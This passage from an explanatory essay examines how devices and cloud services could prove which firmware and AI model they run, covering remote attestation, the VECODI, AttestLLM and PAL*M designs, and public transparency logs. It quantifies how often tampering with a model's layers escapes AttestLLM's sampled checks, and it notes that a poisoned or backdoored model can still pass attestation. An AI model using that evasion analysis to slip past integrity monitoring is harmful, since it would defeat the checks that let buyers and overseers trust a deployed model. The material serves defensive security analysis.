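Defenders of this approach can reply that documents and liability make concealment riskier. If a researcher finds an SDK in the camera that the component list omits, the maker has to explain a false document, which is harder than explaining a carelessly built product. The American case against Apitor similarly used the company's privacy policy as evidence. The maximum fine for breaking the essential requirements is 15 million euros or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and giving an authority misleading information carries a separate fine. New EU liability rules, which cover products sold after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and let courts order a maker to disclose evidence.

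How far this deters a maker depends on the chance of being caught. Concealment pays if

$$G > qP,$$

where $G$ is the gain from the hidden function, $q$ is the probability that someone discovers and proves it, and $P$ is the penalty the maker would actually pay. With a 15-million-euro fine and a one percent chance of discovery, the gain would have to exceed 150,000 euros. At the price that one BADBOX group charged for relaying traffic, and treating a dollar as a euro, about 11,000 boxes relaying 5 gigabytes each would earn that much. BADBOX 2.0 had millions of boxes.

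A company with two billion euros in turnover has much more to lose, since it could be fined up to 50 million euros and shut out of the European market. The reply is therefore strongest for established brands such as Xiaomi or Ecovacs. A seller with no assets in Europe might lose only its stock, though its importer would still be responsible for the product.

Raising $q$ means buying devices and examining them. OPSS did this with a network cable in 2025 and found its fire performance worse than the maker had declared. Testing a camera is less conclusive, because a hidden function can stay inactive during the test, whereas a cable burns the same way whoever tests it. The Cyber Resilience Act requires authorities to carry out coordinated sweeps and lets them buy products under a cover identity, but it does not set how many devices they must open.

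## Proposals for devices to prove which AI model they run

In remote attestation, a device sends a signed measurement of its own software. An examiner could use this to check every camera of the same type as often as necessary without opening any of them, whereas opening a camera shows only what that camera was running that day. Several research groups have extended this method to AI models, so that a device could show which AI model it uses as well as which firmware.

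### Five steps and five roles

The usual vocabulary comes from *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, an informational document from the body that develops the internet's technical standards. The device, called the "attester", sends "evidence" to a "verifier". The verifier judges the evidence and passes the result to a "relying party", which decides how to act on it. A "reference value provider" supplies the fingerprints of acceptable software, and an "endorser" vouches that the device can measure and sign properly. The manufacturer typically acts as both endorser and reference value provider.

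Suppose that a consumer group acts as verifier for the imagined talking bear, and that a parent's phone is the relying party. The check could go like this:

1. The group's server sends the bear a random number $n$ that nobody has used before.
2. Code built permanently into the bear's chip computes the fingerprint $m = H(F)$ of the firmware $F$.
3. The chip signs the fingerprint and the random number with a private key $k$ stored inside it, and returns $m$ and $\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_k(m, n)$.
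4. The server checks the signature with the matching public key, and checks that $m$ is in the set $R$ of reference values.
5. The server sends the result to the parent's phone.

The random number prevents replay. Without it, a bear could keep sending an answer recorded before an update.

Firmware cannot be trusted to measure itself, because an altered version could report the fingerprint of the original. Devices therefore measure in layers. Read-only code in the chip measures the program that starts the device, which measures the operating system before starting it, and so on. Nothing measures the read-only code itself. It belongs to the root of trust, the part that must be assumed trustworthy in any attestation. According to Birkholz and colleagues, the verifier in a typical system accepts the manufacturer's assurance about it.

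An attestation also covers only the components that take part in it. If a product has several processors, each must measure its own software, and one of them must collect the results. If the designer left a second chip with its own radio out of this process, like the ones that Reuters' sources described in solar inverters, the chip would not appear in the evidence.

### Proof that a computation took place

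Attestation shows what software a device holds, but not what the device does with it. A toy bear, for example, could store an approved model and take its replies from a different one. A proof of execution closes this gap because the device's root of trust signs a statement that a particular program ran from start to finish on a particular input and produced a particular output.

*VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built on a microcontroller board of the kind found in cheap gadgets. The board's processor has a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area that ordinary software cannot read or alter. Its protected memory holds 64 kilobytes, too little for the paper's 76-kilobyte image-recognition model. VECODI therefore runs the model in ordinary memory but locks that memory against the device's other software. It also turns off interrupts,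 so nothing else can run until the model has finished. The protected area then signs the result, together with the identity of the program and the model.

One classification took 1,161.76 milliseconds, including 0.83 milliseconds (0.07 percent) for the protection. Signing the proof took another 230 milliseconds, so a classification with a proof took about a fifth longer than one without. Kiri and colleagues leave the signature out of the 0.07 percent because a design that ran everything inside the protected area would also have to sign its results.

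The program that VECODI protects both reads the sensor and runs the model, so a verifier can confirm that a result came from a fresh picture without seeing the picture. For example, a doorbell could prove that it had detected a person without sharing the photograph.

For these guarantees, Kiri and colleagues assume that the code in the protected area has no flaws and that nobody attacks the chip physically. They also trust the model provider, which chooses the model and writes the program that uses it. If that program secretly kept a copy of every picture, the proof would still be valid, because it confirms only that the program ran as written.

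### Spot checks on a language model

Language models are usually far larger than VECODI's model. One with a billion weights, stored at four bits each, takes up roughly half a gigabyte, which is thousands of times as much. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) checks models of this size by sampling.

Before selling the device, the vendor slightly adjusts the model's weights to add a watermark. A language model processes text in successive layers, and the watermark makes each layer's response to certain secret inputs encode a string of bits. While the model is in use, the TEE repeatedly picks a few layers at random, copies them into protected memory, feeds them the secret inputs and reads the bits. If any bit is wrong, the device blocks the model and resets. A separate monitor watches the model's memory so that an attacker cannot swap in another model between checks.

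Let $N$ be the number of layers, $t$ the number that somebody has altered, $k$ the number sampled in each round and $r$ the number of rounds. The chance that the alteration escapes notice is

$$P = \left(\frac{\binom{N-t}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}\right)^{r}.$$

The denominator counts all the ways to choose $k$ layers, and the numerator counts those that avoid every altered layer. With 32 layers, 4 of them altered and 4 sampled, the fraction is 20,475 divided by 35,960, or about 0.57. One round would therefore miss the change more often than not, but ten rounds would miss it only about 0.4 percent of the time. AttestLLM runs a check after every 100 tokens, the word fragments that language models produce, so ten rounds take about 750 words of output. The formula gives these chances of escape for smaller changes to the same model:

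| Altered layers | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.5% | 26% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 76% | 6.6% | 0.03% |
| 4 | 57% | 0.4% | under 0.0001% |

An attacker who could achieve their aim by altering a single layer would thus have a reasonable chance of going undetected through a long conversation, but not through a week of use.

The formula assumes that an altered layer always fails its check. Zhang and colleagues tested this by retraining four randomly chosen layers of a model with eight billion weights, and all four failed. But a watermark is a looser test than a fingerprint, which changes if any weight changes. A watermark shows only that a layer still responds correctly to the secret inputs, so the security depends on keeping those inputs from the attacker.

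The checks slowed the models by 8 to 9 percent on average. Running the whole model inside the TEE instead made them roughly six to seven times slower. The test hardware had 16 gigabytes of memory, as much as many laptops, so the design suits expensive phones much better than toys.

### Evidence from a data centre

Most talking toys use a cloud model, which runs on machines far more capable of attestation than the toys are. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for a company to prove facts about a large model, called properties, to an outsider such as a regulator or customer without handing over the model or its training data. A company might prove that it trained a model on a particular dataset, that a model achieved a particular test score or that a chat reply came from a particular model.

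PAL\*M runs the operation inside a protected virtual machine on an Intel processor, connected to an NVIDIA graphics chip that can also attest to its own configuration. It measures all inputs and outputs, and the hardware signs the measurements. Training data is harder to measure because it does not fit in protected memory and training programs read it in random order, which would change an ordinary hash, or digital fingerprint. PAL\*M uses a type of hash that gives the same result in any order. A simple way to build one is to add up the hashes of the individual records. The overhead was under 11 percent for common operations.

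Chantasantitam and colleagues assume that the company running the machine may be dishonest, and design the system so that the company cannot produce false evidence. The outsider has to trust Intel and NVIDIA instead, and the analysis again leaves out physical attacks on the hardware.

A system like this could settle disputes such as the one over which model wrote the replies of Alilo's bunny, if the model's operator attached evidence to each reply and Alilo passed it on to testers. A toy maker could prove how the model behind its bear scored on a published set of child-safety questions. The value of that score would depend on the quality of the questions. The evidence would also have to cover the instructions that the maker's server adds to each conversation, because these could change the model's answers.

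### Whom the designs protect

AttestLLM is designed to protect the vendor from someone in the supply chain, such as a reseller, who replaces the vendor's model with an unauthorised one. The vendor chooses the secret inputs and can watermark any model, including one that slants its answers or that someone has poisoned, and that model would pass every check.

Buyers would benefit because a reseller could no longer secretly replace the model. This matters because some television boxes have picked up malware between the factory and the shop. But an owner who installed a model of her own choice would also count as an attacker, and her device would reset itself.

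VECODI protects the model provider against device owners who want to copy the model, and people who rely on the results against malware on the device. It also lets the provider limit how many times a customer may run the model. For a buyer, this power is uncomfortably close to the command that disabled Narayanan's iLife vacuum, although here the limit is an open part of the design.

The same priorities appear elsewhere in the field. One use of attestation that Birkholz and colleagues describe is stopping attackers, "potentially the customer themselves", from seeing the AI model inside a device. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works on AI models that run on devices. Half of the proposed defences dealt with theft of intellectual property, although only about a quarter of the papers on attacks did. This is unsurprising, since manufacturers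 decide what goes into a device and have a financial reason to protect their models.

Attestation can also give a company more control over its customers. A server that requires attestation can refuse service to any device whose software has changed, including one whose owner has removed a tracker. PAL\*M avoids most of these problems by not assuming that the supplier is honest, but it works only in data centres.

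### What a buyer would need

A supplier who holds a copy of the signing key can sign the approved fingerprint on any computer while the device runs a different model. The verifier would see a valid signature on the correct fingerprint. A buyer who distrusts the supplier therefore needs a root of trust that the supplier does not control.

The chip maker is the obvious candidate to vouch for a device's key. A chip can generate its own secret key and never reveal it, and the chip maker can certify the matching public key. A toy brand that bought the chip could not then forge evidence. The toy's buyer would have to trust the chip maker instead, which may not help if the buyer is worried about a government that both companies are subject to. Birkholz and colleagues mention another option, analysing a specific device and recording its key as trustworthy. A laboratory could do this for the toy bears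 it has in hand, but not for those already in children's homes.

The verifier also needs reference values, the fingerprints it should accept, and these have to be public. If only the supplier knows them, only the supplier can act as verifier, and a parent learns only that the supplier is satisfied. There is no settled common format for publishing reference values yet. IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* still listed the leading proposal as a draft in early 2026.

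Finally, someone independent must have examined the software behind each reference value. A match proves that the bear runs file $F$, which is useful only if someone knows what $F$ does. A reproducible build would let an examiner read the source code instead of the compiled file. An AI model is harder to examine, because attesting its identity does not reveal behaviour that someone planted in it during training.

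### How a public log exposes a private update

A government could order a phone maker to prepare a special version of its firmware for one journalist. The firmware would have a valid signature, and examining other people's phones would not reveal it. Public logs of software versions are meant to expose this kind of update.

Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency* (2023) describes a log of the official firmware for Google's own phones. Anyone can read it. Google can add entries but cannot change or delete old ones without detection, because the log is a Merkle tree, a structure that combines the fingerprints of all the entries into a single one. For four entries $L_1$ to $L_4$, with $h_i = H(L_i)$, the combined fingerprint or root is

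$$R = H\big(H(h_1 \,\|\, h_2)\,\|\,H(h_3 \,\|\, h_4)\big),$$

where $\|$ means joining two values end to end. Changing any entry changes the root. To show that $L_3$ is in the log, someone needs to supply only $h_4$ and $H(h_1 \| h_2)$, from which anyone can recompute $R$. For a log of a million entries, about 20 such values are enough. A second calculation shows that a newer root extends an older one and does not rewrite it. Outside parties called witnesses do this continually, according to Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency Technical Details Page*.

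The maker of the journalist's special firmware now has three poor options. If it leaves the firmware out of the log, the journalist can discover that her version is missing. If it adds the firmware, everyone can see an entry for a version that nobody else has received, and researchers can ask what it is. If it shows her a doctored copy of the log, the copy's root will differ from the one the witnesses hold.

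This works only if somebody checks. A Pixel owner has to connect the phone to a computer and run several command-line tools. Few people will do this, but the maker cannot know in advance which targets will. The basic check also uses a fingerprint reported by the phone's own software, which sufficiently malicious firmware could falsify. Google documents a fuller procedure for owners who want more certainty.

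Apple's devices automatically check the servers that handle their more demanding AI requests. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that an iPhone encrypts each request so that only servers whose attested software matches a release in a public log can read it. The servers' model files have the same protection against tampering as the code. Apple also removes identifying information from requests and passes them through a relay run by another company, so that nobody can steer one person's requests to a compromised server.

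Outsiders can also examine the software. Apple promised to publish every production version within 90 days of its appearing in the log. MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024) reports that researchers can inspect releases, check the log's consistency and start a copy of the server software on a Mac. Apple has published the source code for only some components.

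At first Apple designed the server chips, wrote the software and ran the log. In June 2026 it extended the system to Google's data centres, where it could not rely on its own hardware. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* states that, for components that could leak user data, attestation there relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. A single dishonest chip maker should therefore be unable to forge the evidence. This is the closest of the schemes here to a root of trust outside the supplier's control, although Apple alone still decides which software its devices will trust.

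### Phones from other makers

Google has also extended its logs beyond its own phones. They now cover its production Android apps released after 1 May 2026 and the system modules that it updates separately from the rest of Android, The Hacker News (2026) reports. According to Google's *Evolving Verifiable Trust*, a signature shows where software came from, while a log entry is "a certificate of intent". A malicious module signed with a stolen Google key would have a valid signature but would be missing from the log. Google was still planning to connect the module log to a network of witnesses, according to its *Android Mainline Modules Transparency*.

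The extension covers cheap phones from foreign makers, but only the Google software on them. The owner of a Xiaomi phone could check Google's app store but not the browser that downloaded the word list found by the Lithuanian centre. Google encourages other manufacturers to publish their own logs.

A firmware log would also miss changes made on a server, such as new settings for a single robot or a different model behind every Kumma bear. A special build for one customer would be much harder to spot in a log with dozens of regional variants than among the handful of releases for a Pixel.

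### Certificates for cheap devices

Matter, a smart-home standard run by an industry group called the Connectivity Standards Alliance, already brings attestation to inexpensive devices such as light bulbs and plugs. The Alliance's *Attestation* describes the process for adding a device to a home network. The owner's phone or hub sends the device a random number. The device signs it with a private key unique to that unit, and returns a certificate for the key along with a statement, signed by the Alliance, that the product has passed Matter's tests. The phone or hub then follows a chain of certificates from the device up to an authority on the Alliance's approved list.

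This shows that a Matter device is a genuine, certified product. The certification tests check that it follows the Matter standard, but not where it sends recordings or what else it can do. Videostrong's television boxes were also genuine products of a manufacturer certified under Google's separate scheme. An authority associated with the manufacturer issues the certificate that identifies each Matter device, so the supplier is still part of the root of trust.

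Matter lets a device include fingerprints of its firmware, which a hub can compare with a public ledger, but both the fingerprints and the check are optional. According to Silicon Labs' *Matter Distributed Compliance Ledger*, anyone can read the ledger, which lists each product's certification status and current firmware version. If fingerprints were compulsory, the ledger could begin to work as a public log for cheap devices. The hub would have to repeat the check after every update, because it happens when a device joins the network.

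The Matter standard now covers more of the devices that worry buyers. Version 1.5 added support for cameras, according to the Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Matter 1.5 Introduces Cameras, Closures, and Enhanced Energy Management Capabilities*. Version 1.6 added no new kinds of device, according to the Alliance's *Matter 1.6 Enables More Intuitive Setup, Multi-Ecosystem Experiences, and Context-Driven Control*. Talking toys do not seem to have a category in the standard.

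None of this identifies an AI model unless the measured firmware includes the model. Developers can sign model files separately. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released the first full version of a tool that fingerprints every file in a model and signs the list. Anyone who downloads the model can then confirm that it is the one the developer released. The signature does not show that a particular device uses that model, or that the model behaves well.

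### The bear again

A 40-dollar toy bear could probably perform the basic steps of attestation. VECODI ran on a board with 256 kilobytes of memory, and many cheap chips can already check the signature on their own firmware. But attesting the bear's firmware would mainly prove that it sends the child's speech to the expected server. A parent who wanted to know which model answered, or what happened to the recording, would need evidence from the server.

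A parent who distrusts the toy maker would need software from a different company to check that evidence, because the maker wrote the bear's software and may also have written the app on the parent's phone. An independent app could compare the evidence with a public log, but only if the maker agreed to supply the evidence. Apple can enforce its check because it controls both the phone and the server software. No scheme described here provides independent checking software for a toy.
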